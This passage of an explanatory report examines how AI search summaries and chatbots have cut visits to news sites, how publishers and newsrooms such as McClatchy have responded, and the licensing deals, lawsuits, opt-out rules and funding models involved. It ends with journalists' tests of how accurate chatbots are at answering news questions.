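Chatbots add to the loss. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's. If every one of those requests would otherwise have been a Google search, which is a generous assumption, Google would have lost a sixth of its searches to ChatGPT. With 16% fewer clicks on the remaining searches, websites would get about 30% fewer visits from Google. For the fifty news sites, that would be roughly 10% of all visits, or about a quarter of the fall since July 2024. The calculation leaves out other chatbots, but it also assumes that AI Overviews hurt news sites as much as other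 sites.

The sources of the lost visits support the same conclusion. Tobitt reports that search's share of visits fell from 32% in July 2024 to 30% in July 2026. Applying these average shares to the total visits gives an approximate split of the losses between search and other sources.

| Visits to the 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9 billion | 3.1 billion | −1.8 billion |
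| From search | 1.57 billion | 0.93 billion | −0.64 billion |
| From elsewhere | 3.33 billion | 2.17 billion | −1.16 billion |

Almost two-thirds of the lost visits had come from sources other than search, which AI Overviews did not directly affect. AI Overviews may have reduced these visits indirectly if people discover news sites through search and later visit them directly, as Calzada and Gil suggested happens with aggregators. For example, someone who never clicks on a local paper's article in 2024 may not go directly to its site in 2026. Nobody has measured this effect, and a two-week experiment is too short to detect it.

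Other causes of the decline are easier to identify. CNN began charging its most regular readers in October 2024. Visits to the BBC fell by 16% in the year to July 2025 as it tested a paywall in the United States, a loss that Search Engine Land said had little to do with AI. Audiences are also moving to apps such as TikTok. The Reuters Institute reports that all the growth in online news video is on platforms that news organisations do not own. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, rose by 179% in three years. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that publishers had been losing direct visits, and searches for their names, for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. The decline also extends beyond news. Southern (2026) reports in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows* that visits to the world's million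 most visited websites fell by 12% from an earlier peak.

AI Overviews don't explain all of the loss from search. Search visits to the fifty news sites fell by 42%, well above the 16% that the experiment implies. UCLA Anderson Review cites a finding by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that the share of people clicking on ordinary results fell by 41% in a year even on searches with no AI Overview. The cause is unclear. A fall in election searches would also have reduced news sites' visits from Google.

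Large American sites may also not be representative of other news sites. Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of publishers around the world, found that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Weekly page views from all sources fell by only 6% over roughly the same period, partly because more readers came directly or moved from one page to another on the same site. Over two years, search traffic fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A small local paper that got 55% of its visits from search would lose a third of all its visits if its search traffic fell by 60%.

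Visits from chatbots have not made up for the lost visits. ChatGPT sent publishers more than three times as many page views at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but all chatbots combined supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. At the fifty largest American news sites, generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of visits in July 2026. On this evidence, AI answers, unlike Google News, take away more visits than they send.

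### Google's replies

Google disputes much of this. When Pew published its figures, the company objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", meaning that the searches Pew studied were unrepresentative. The experiment provides a partial check. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an AI Overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of about 40%. Hiding the summaries at random gave almost the same result, so the simple comparison was not misleading, at least in that sample.

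Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has argued that clicks after an AI Overview are of higher quality. If so, the summaries would mainly remove visits from people who would have left at once. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how often visitors pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed, so the visits that AI Overviews prevented seem to have been as good as the rest.

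Google also suggests that AI answers lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. The experiment found no difference in the number of searches, but it is a weaker test of this claim because people had been seeing AI Overviews for more than a year and were unlikely to change their habits in two weeks.

In August 2025 Reid wrote that the total number of clicks Google sends to websites was "relatively stable". This could be true even as newspapers lose visits, if other sites gain them. Substack's visits from search nearly quadrupled in three years.

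Google's strongest point is that it turns AI Overviews off for searches about breaking or developing stories and shows a row of links to news articles instead. The Reuters Institute found that this restriction applied in Britain to searches about the latest events in the Iran war, but that background questions about the war still produced AI Overviews. The restriction may also loosen, as AI Overviews spread to new kinds of search during 2025. The search analytics company Semrush found that searches for a particular website made up 0.84% of those that produced an AI Overview in January and 10.33% in October.

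A publisher cannot restore the lost clicks by withdrawing its own articles. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features. But if a newspaper opts out or blocks AI crawlers, a summary written from other sites still appears at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole summary, so their results do not show what a single publisher would gain by opting out.

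The restriction on breaking news protects an investigation only while it is new. If a newspaper reveals that the housing authority overpaid a contractor, someone who searches for the story that day should see a link to it. A month later, someone who asks why the authority's director resigned may get an AI Overview and may not visit the newspaper's site. Explanations, recipes and advice have no such protection, and they helped pay for investigative reporting when newspapers sold them together with the news.

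## What AI has changed in newsrooms so far

A publisher that fears losing readers to AI can try to keep AI companies away from its articles, change what it publishes, use AI itself or cut staff. American publishers have done all four since ChatGPT came out, and the evidence on each comes from different years and different kinds of newspaper.

### The first eighteen months

Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman studied publishers' earliest responses in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. Their main analysis runs from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. They stopped there because the effect of AI Overviews would have been hard to separate from that of publishers' own choices. Their core sample is 30 large websites classed as newspaper publishers under an official industry code, including CNN, ESPN and BuzzFeed as well as the *New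 York Times*. Even the smallest had about 190 million visits in 2023, and none belongs to a small local paper.

Most of these publishers tried to keep AI companies out by naming their crawlers in robots.txt, a public file that asks crawlers to stay away from a site's pages. Zhao and Berman found from archived copies of these files that 24 of the 30 sites had blocked AI crawlers. The sites began blocking at different times from mid-2023, which made a difference-in-differences comparison possible.

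In the six weeks after a site began blocking AI crawlers, its visits fell by about 7% relative to the other sites on each of three measures. One measure tracks browsing by a panel of American households, so the fall is probably not just the loss of the crawlers' visits. But the panel is small, and its estimate is consistent with a change between a 14% fall and a 2% rise. When Zhao and Berman gave the blocking sites random dates instead of the real ones, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall.

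The effect may not last, since after about 20 weeks it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Sites ranked below the top 100 showed no fall. The cause is also unclear. Zhao and Berman think that AI systems mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting its site. However, publishers blocked OpenAI's crawlers first, and the best known of these gathers text for training models. Blocking it could hardly have changed ChatGPT's answers about a newspaper within six weeks.

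Large publishers did not publish more text when AI made it easier to produce. Zhao and Berman counted the elements on publishers' web pages and compared them with those of 100 large retail sites, to allow for changes that affected the whole web. Relative to the retailers, the number of elements that hold articles fell by 31%, though that estimate is uncertain. Buttons, forms and other interactive elements rose by 68%, and advertising and tracking code by 50%. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards richer content that AI cannot easily copy. That interpretation is generous, because their estimate for images and video does not clearly differ from the trend at retailers, and the interactive elements include features such as sign-up forms, which are not journalism.

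Zhao and Berman also looked at job advertisements. After the post-pandemic hiring boom ended, publishers advertised fewer jobs of every kind, but advertisements for writers, editors and producers fell more slowly than the rest, so their share rose. As with the local papers that competed with the *New York Times*, the share can rise while newsrooms shrink. Advertisements also leave out departures, so a newspaper that loses ten reporters and advertises for two adds two to the count.

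### Fewer names on stories

To see whether newsrooms were shrinking, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, counted the different author names on articles at 294 American news sites each month. The total fell steadily, from 157,000 in March 2018 to 38,000 in September 2026, a drop of 76%. The decline was under way more than four and a half years before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI cannot have started it.

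Carragher and Carley counted names separately at each site, so an AP reporter whose work appears on 50 sites adds 50 to the total. The 2018 total averages more than 500 names per site, far more than most local newsrooms employ. The names come from GDELT, an automatically collected database of news articles, which has gaps because some newspaper chains blocked its crawler. The total has a correlation of 0.87 with official figures for newspaper employment, but two series that both fall for eight years tend to correlate strongly. The decline is therefore more certain than its size.

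Large layoffs explain only part of the fall in author names. Among outlets whose owners cut at least 100 jobs, 44% had a lasting fall in the number of author names within six months, compared with 33% of similar outlets without such a cut. The second group later caught up, so many newsrooms evidently shrank through staff losses too small to announce.

News organisations have continued to announce job cuts. Press Gazette counted more than 3,000 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2025, and *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) describes further cuts at USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) and the AP. The reasons vary, so a count of job cuts cannot show how many AI caused. The AP laid off 20 American journalists as it moved from print towards visual journalism, and later moved 19 video production jobs to India. USA Today Co. blamed changes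 in audiences, technology and advertising.

### McClatchy's plan to rebuild around AI

McClatchy, a chain with 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, shows how hard it is to tell even at one company whether AI is displacing or complementing journalists. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers, about 30% of its employees in the NewsGuild union. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) draws on a recording of a staff meeting on 6 November, in which executives told employees that the company's local journalism was no longer a viable business and that the company needed AI to survive.

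Jeff Dorsey, McClatchy's chief operating officer, said that under a plan called Project Catalyst, AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would take over repetitive tasks throughout the company. He hoped this would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat." McClatchy has also launched four websites, on true crime, the coastal South, outdoor life and college sport. Its new lifestyle sites carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content, and the subsidiary that supports them also sells goods such as a $249 cap that is supposed to regrow hair. Kristine Sherred, a reporter in Tacoma and a union leader, said staff concluded that the company's meeting on the plan "wasn't about news."

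An unnamed person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that AI was not behind the layoffs, and attributed them to "business performance in some areas". Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Sacramento Bee*, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that AI was "clearly part of the plan". Both accounts could be true if AI did not replace the reporters but did affect the company's income or how it planned to spend what remained.

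There is little sign that software took over the reporters' work. Tacoma's newspaper lost its only journalist covering city hall, the county government and local schools. The *Charlotte Observer* lost its only two investigative reporters, and the *Kansas City Star* lost a team that covered government accountability. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive in charge of local news, wrote in a memo quoted by Noveck that the company had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years, hoping to strengthen its business. He said it had measured the results and could not keep investing where subscribers showed too little interest.

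AI may have contributed to McClatchy's layoffs by reducing its income. In one year its paid digital subscribers fell by 17% and its unique visitors by 39%, though AI answers explain only part of the fall in visits to American news sites generally. The company also has large debts, and its chief financial officer said repayments consume much of its profit (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). According to the media newsletter Status, it has cut costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020, and had already closed its Washington bureau and its real-time news operation. McClatchy might well have dismissed reporters even without AI.

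The journalists who remain have to work with AI. One McClatchy tool, the CSA, turns a reporter's finished story into summaries and other versions. McClatchy compares it to a word processor and says people must review what it produces, according to a description quoted in TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. In May 2026, reporters at several papers withheld their names from the new versions. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* explains that how these articles are credited depends on the local union contract. The *Miami Herald* labels them as AI work based on a named reporter's original, while the non-union *Centre Daily Times* has credited "reporting by" that reporter.

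The tool produces more articles from the same reporting, so any benefit to original reporting depends on how McClatchy uses the extra income. Before the September layoffs, the company defended its use of AI by pointing out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. The layoffs were much larger than that gain.

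### Machine-written articles in ordinary newspapers

Other American newspapers besides McClatchy's also publish text written by AI. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all.

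Small newspapers used AI more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, which fits Zhao and Berman's finding that large publishers were not increasing their output of text. But a minority of small papers accounted for most of this use, and the share at the median small paper was only about 3%. Weather reports had the highest rate, at 28%, compared with 5% for crime and courts. Among owners, the rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles, and guest writers such as politicians and executives were much more likely to use AI than regular columnists.

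Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it.

All these figures depend on the detector, and some of Russell's co-authors work for the company that makes it. To measure how often it wrongly flags human writing, Russell's team ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, almost none of which could have been written with ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the main sample would be false alarms. But opinion columns in national newspapers are probably an easy test, and the detector might wrongly flag formulaic weather or sports reports more often.

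A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human, but on only 392 of 500 that it had classed as AI-generated. If GPTZero treated the mixed articles in the same way, both detectors would flag about 7% of the full sample. The national figure therefore looks sound to within a few points, but neither program is a safe basis for accusing an individual reporter. Keierleber's article includes a similar estimate by the company Originality.ai that AI may have written up to 20% of recent articles in McClatchy's newspapers, with a warning that such tools are imprecise.

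A detector also cannot show whether there is any reporting behind an article. An article that AI wrote from a journalist's notes on a council meeting gets the same label as one it wrote from a press release. Of the flagged articles that contained a long quotation, 76% had at least one that Pangram classified as human, so many of them probably draw on something a real person said.

Russell and colleagues also checked 200 articles by hand for invented or false claims. They found at least one such claim in 41 of the 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 it had classed as human. One story about a board meeting contained quotations that do not appear in the meeting's transcript. Another, about the newspaper's own history, misstated how many days a week the paper is printed.

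With so few articles, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. Some of the gap may reflect thin editing at the small papers that use AI most. If the two rates held across the whole sample, humans would still write most of the articles with false claims, because they still write most of the news. About 2% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a false claim, and between 4% and 5% would be human-written and contain one.

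### Earnings reports and unattended meetings

Software can also produce news that nobody would otherwise have written. In 2014 the AP began to automate short articles about companies' quarterly earnings. The program, which was not generative AI, inserted figures from a data feed into prepared sentences. This suited stories that are much the same every time. The AP went from about 300 of these articles a quarter to more than 3,000, most of them about companies that its reporters had not been covering. The software complemented the AP's journalists, but it uncovered no new information, because the companies had already published the results.

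The *San Francisco Chronicle* has a tool that comes closer to original reporting. Its reporters cannot attend every meeting of the region's nine counties, more than 100 municipalities and many other public bodies. Online Journalism Awards' *San Francisco Chronicle* describes how the tool monitors, transcribes and summarises these meetings. If a summary mentioned that a council had doubled the price of a contract, a reporter could ask why. Without the tool or a reporter in the room, few people would know what was said at these public meetings.

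AI has sometimes done work in an investigation that people could not have done in the time available. In 2023 the *New York Times* trained image-recognition software to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters as large as those 2,000-pound bombs leave. Journalists chose the question, checked the results by hand, identified more than 200 such craters and established what they meant.

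## Who will pay for reporting

If AI answers reduce the income that pays for journalists, the money could come instead from AI companies, readers, donors or governments. Any of these sources could help a large newspaper, but it is harder to find one that reaches small newspapers and pays them more when they report more.

### What AI companies have paid

News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and many British and Australian papers, has the largest known AI licences. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* values News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay the company up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to Roush's *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (2026). Together the two deals bring in roughly $100 million a year.

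Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. That is nearly 1% of the *Times* company's 2024 revenue. Sulzberger says the *Times* spent more than $2 billion on journalism in 2025. Ten such deals would cover only 10% to 12% of that cost, and few publishers could attract ten.

The invented newspaper, a smaller publisher, earns 8 million from advertisers and 3 million from readers. A licence worth 1% of its revenue would bring in 0.11 million. If AI cost it 12% of its advertising income, it would lose 0.96 million, so the licence would replace about a ninth of the loss.

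AI companies could afford to pay more. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, estimates that less than half of 1% of private American investment in AI goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. That investment reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, so half of 1% would be about $1.75 billion, less than the *Times* alone spends on journalism in a year. Sulzberger bases his estimate on the few deals whose size is known, and the *Times* is suing some AI companies.

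Most other publishers keep their terms secret. Meta signed seven deals in December 2025, including ones with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and the magazine publisher People Inc. Condé Nast, publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, has since signed one too (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for one quarter of 2026, but that figure includes income from Apple News. A consultant quoted by Davies thinks Condé Nast's articles on products and lifestyle could help Meta's shopping features. Some licence money may therefore pay for work that involves little original reporting.

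In November 2026, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time (Ehsan, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, 2026). This fits the prediction that AI companies would buy general news from a few agencies.

Most publishers have no licensing deal with an AI company. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), while the United States alone has thousands of newspapers. A Reuters Institute article reports that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Scott Purcell, who co-founded the independent Australian site Man of Many, calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception. He told AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects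 licences to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

### What the licences cover

A licence can cover training a model on articles, or live use, in which a chatbot looks up articles while it answers a question. Meta's agreement with News Corp lets Meta do both, training on archives and retrieving new stories for its users. OpenAI can show News Corp's articles in its answers and use them to improve its products, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). Microsoft's agreement with the Australian publisher Nine concerns live use. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant shows headlines, snippets and summaries, and directs people to Nine's sites for the full story.

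Kelly finds that training is becoming a smaller part of AI companies' deals with publishers. That should favour reporting, because training can use existing archives, whereas live answers about current events need new stories every day.

The method of payment can also affect which stories a newspaper commissions. People Inc. gives Meta unlimited access for a flat fee, while Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the British *Mirror* and *Express*, according to use (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In the housing authority example, AI answers took 30,000 of the 120,000 expected visits and left the story 2,000 short of its cost. A payment of 0.07 for each lost visit, about a third of what the visit would have earned, would bring in 2,100 and make the investigation worth commissioning. A flat fee could keep the newspaper open, and a publisher with nothing new to offer might struggle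 to renew it. But the newspaper would receive the fee whether or not it investigated anything, so its editor would have little reason to approve one more story.

### What the courts have decided

American courts are still deciding whether AI companies need licences. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now handling the case along with about a dozen similar ones. The main dispute is over fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

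Stein has already narrowed the case. In April 2025 he let the main copyright claims proceed but dismissed the claims of unfair competition by misappropriation, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Those claims resemble the one the AP won against INS in 1918, so the 1918 ruling is unlikely to help the publishers. In December 2025 he ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions telling bots not to copy a site count as a technical lock under copyright law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). He dismissed further claims in August 2026.

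In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule on the central questions without a trial. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced text word for word. The publishers also argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole archives to build products that answer the questions people used to bring to news sites.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI products reduce visits to publishers' sites. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less, which fits what Padilla and his colleagues found for the largest sites. The publishers point to Microsoft's records, in which people clicked through to their sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, but the public version of their filing omits the numbers. Neither finding concerns Google's AI Overviews,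 for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

OpenAI also argues that publishers who had not yet blocked its browsing bot gave it implied permission to copy their pages. If Stein agrees, small newspapers that never changed their settings could have the weakest claims.

The judge had still not ruled on fair use when Hendrix (2026) published *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* on 11 November. He had just accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Stiglitz joined one supporting the publishers, and the Justice Department has backed OpenAI. In two California cases in 2025, judges found that training on books was fair use. The *Times* replies that the writers who sued in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). One of the two judges suggested that news might be more vulnerable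 to this competition than other kinds of writing.

The court could rule partly for each side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told it that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If the court agreed, publishers could charge for fetching and reproducing their pages, the use that depends most on new reporting. But even if publishers won completely, chatbots could still take the facts from someone else's lawful rewrite.

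Suing is also expensive. The *Times* company had spent $20 million on AI cases by June 2026, its chief executive said in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). That is about what Amazon pays the company each year, and far more than a local newspaper could spend. Some cases end in a deal, as when the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled with OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Publishers including CNN and the *Chicago Tribune* are also suing the AI search company Perplexity.

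### Google and the right to opt out

Newspapers find it harder to refuse Google than OpenAI, because they need to appear in Google's search results. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority estimates that Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the country. For the first two years of AI Overviews, publishers could not keep their articles out of the summaries without damaging their listings in ordinary search.

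Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google the same year, partly because publishers had no way to opt out of AI Overviews. The investigation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

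Britain went further on 3 June 2026, when the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI search features and from fine-tuning, the adjustment of AI models after their main training. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. It has until early March 2027 to comply and must report on its progress every six months during the first year. Opting out does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search. Google is testing the control with a small number of British sites and plans to extend it worldwide, as Stan reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

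The order does not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations and says it may bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" if necessary.

Google has begun paying some publishers in connection with AI. It announced its first such deals in December 2025, but described them as extensions of existing partnerships and did not call them licences. That description may let it support chosen publishers without conceding that it owes money for AI Overviews. In November 2026, White's newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content* (2026) listed a report that Mediahuis, a large European newspaper group, had secretly made a €40 million deal with Google.

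### Refusing alone

Opting out gives a publisher bargaining power only if Google can't get the same facts elsewhere. Suppose that ten newspapers carry the same national story and 1,000 people search for it. Without an AI Overview, they would click 600 times, or 60 per newspaper. With an Overview, they click 380 times, or 38 per newspaper. A newspaper that opts out loses its link in the summary and gets perhaps 35 clicks, while Google can still summarise the other nine. If all ten opted out and nobody else had the story, Google would have nothing to summarise, and each newspaper would get 60 clicks.

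These numbers are invented, but the gap between 600 and 380 is close to what Agarwal and Sen measured. Every newspaper has a reason to stay in, although all ten would gain by leaving together. German publishers faced a similar choice over Google News in 2014 and soon gave in. Large publishers that blocked AI crawlers also appear to have lost visits at first.

A local newspaper with an exclusive story is harder to replace, at least until another site rewrites the story. But Google has little reason to pay for answers about one town's housing authority. Publishers could bargain for more as a group, but a consultant told the Reuters Institute that this is difficult because the news industry is fragmented and faces a handful of very rich companies.

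### Link-payment laws in Australia and Canada

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 and Canada's Online News Act of 2023 were meant to make Google and Facebook negotiate payments to publishers for news. The two countries' experience suggests that compulsory payment works only on companies that need the news.

Facebook briefly blocked news in Australia in 2021 to protest against the proposed code. Google and Facebook then signed agreements with Australian publishers, but in March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its agreements. In Canada, Meta responded to the new law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram, the Tow Center reports. Google continued to carry news and in November 2023 agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year.

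California proposed a similar law in 2023. Google threatened to remove links to the state's news sites from its search results and paused its licensing agreements there.

AI companies may find it harder to give up news. Meta used to say that people did not come to Facebook for news, but it now pays News Corp for news to use in its AI products. Davies points out that whenever Meta launches its Muse assistant in another country, it gains users who ask about local news, sport and politics. But an AI company can drop a newspaper's links and still repeat its facts. A law that made AI companies pay only for links would give them a reason to stop linking, and publishers would lose the few visits that chatbots send them.

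The Canadian payment avoids part of this problem. Google pays a fixed sum, which publishers share largely according to how many journalists they employ. Hiring a reporter therefore brings a publisher more money even if nobody clicks on the reporter's stories. But because the total is fixed, each hire also reduces what other publishers receive.

### How many readers will pay

Most commercial publishers are counting mainly on subscribers, but the number of subscribers has stopped growing. According to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026), which summarises the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 17% of people in 20 richer countries paid for online news in 2026, down from 18% a year earlier. The American share fell from 20% to 16%, and the British share stayed at 10%. In most countries, the share who pay seems to have a ceiling between 10% and 20%.

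Some countries are exceptions. In Norway 40% of people pay, and in Sweden 32% do. In Ireland the share has risen 10 percentage points since 2020, to 22%, as all four major quality newspapers came to charge for access. The ceiling may therefore depend partly on how many good articles people can read free.

AI answers could make it harder for publishers to gain subscribers. The survey links the stagnation in subscriptions to a fall of 12 percentage points since 2021 in the share of people who use news organisations' own sites and apps. Publishers therefore reach fewer potential subscribers, and the loss of visits from search reduces that number further.

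Subscriptions suit national newspapers best. The *Times* passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and could have 15 million by the end of 2027, according to an OpenAI court filing that cites the paper's success as evidence that AI has not harmed it. A local newsroom that costs 500,000 a year would need 5,000 subscribers paying 100 each. If 16% of adults pay for online news, a town of about 31,000 adults could support that newsroom only if everyone who pays for news chose the local paper. If only a quarter did, the newsroom would need an area with 125,000 adults. Many towns that need a reporter at council meetings are much smaller.

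### Donors and governments

Donors and governments can pay for reporting whether or not readers or advertisers want it. Press Forward, a coalition of American foundations, promised in 2023 to spend more than $500 million on local news over five years. That is about $100 million a year, or about a quarter of 1% of the annual advertising revenue that American newspapers have lost since 2000. But paying for a newspaper's reporting costs much less than replacing the whole newspaper. If a reporter costs $100,000 a year, $100 million would pay for 1,000 of them.

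Investigative reporting has benefited most visibly from donations. ProPublica and the Center for Investigative Reporting, both American non-profits, specialise in stories that are expensive to produce and may attract few readers. However, donors can stop giving, and small towns without wealthy residents or a local foundation have fewer donors to ask.

Technology companies have been especially unreliable donors. Google promised $1 billion over three years for journalism in October 2020, and Facebook promised the same in February 2021, when governments were threatening to regulate them. By 2023 Facebook had largely withdrawn from news and Google had reduced its support, according to the Tow Center. OpenAI now funds journalism projects while publishers are suing it.

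Public money can reach places that other sources miss. Since 2018 the BBC, which households pay for through a licence fee, has funded about 165 reporters at local news organisations in Britain. They cover councils and other public bodies, and many outlets can use their stories. AI answers that repeat their findings do not endanger their salaries, which do not depend on website visits. Norway also subsidises newspapers, and the subsidies matter most to some local papers.

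Public funding depends on politicians, whom the reporters are supposed to watch. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. Rural stations, which often have few local donors, relied on that money most.

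## How accurate AI news is and where readers turn

If chatbots often get the news wrong, some readers may go back to newspapers and pay for them. For these errors to help publishers, newspapers would have to be more accurate than chatbots, and readers would have to notice the difference and act on it.

### Journalists mark the chatbots' answers

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In all, 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.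 They looked for errors in facts and quotations, claims the cited source did not support, opinion presented as fact, slanted wording attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context.

They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, some of which gave no source. Gemini had a significant fault in 76% of its answers, nearly always because of sourcing. The other three had rates between 30% and 37%, so leaving Gemini out would lower the overall figure to about 34%.

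Errors of fact or quotation that could materially mislead a reader appeared in 20% of answers, and the rate hardly differed among the four chatbots. Many of these errors came from outdated information. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope, although he had died in April. Perplexity invented quotations from a trade union and the city council in an answer about a strike in Birmingham.

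The journalists asked the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers allowed them in for the test, so an ordinary user might get worse answers. On the other hand, the scorers worked for organisations that want AI companies to credit them, and a bad link matters more to a broadcaster than to a reader who never clicks. The 20% figure is the better guide to how often people would have been misinformed.

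AI search tools also did poorly at sourcing in a Tow Center test from early 2025. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, researchers gave eight tools material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify and credit each article. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong.

### What newer models get right

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37% in the six months between the two. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237. The BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

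Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026. Evidence on newer models comes from other tests with different questions.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026. Each day it drew 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six BBC services in different languages. Four of the models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, answered more than 90% correctly. GPT-5 answered 85% correctly, and an older, smaller OpenAI model 69%.

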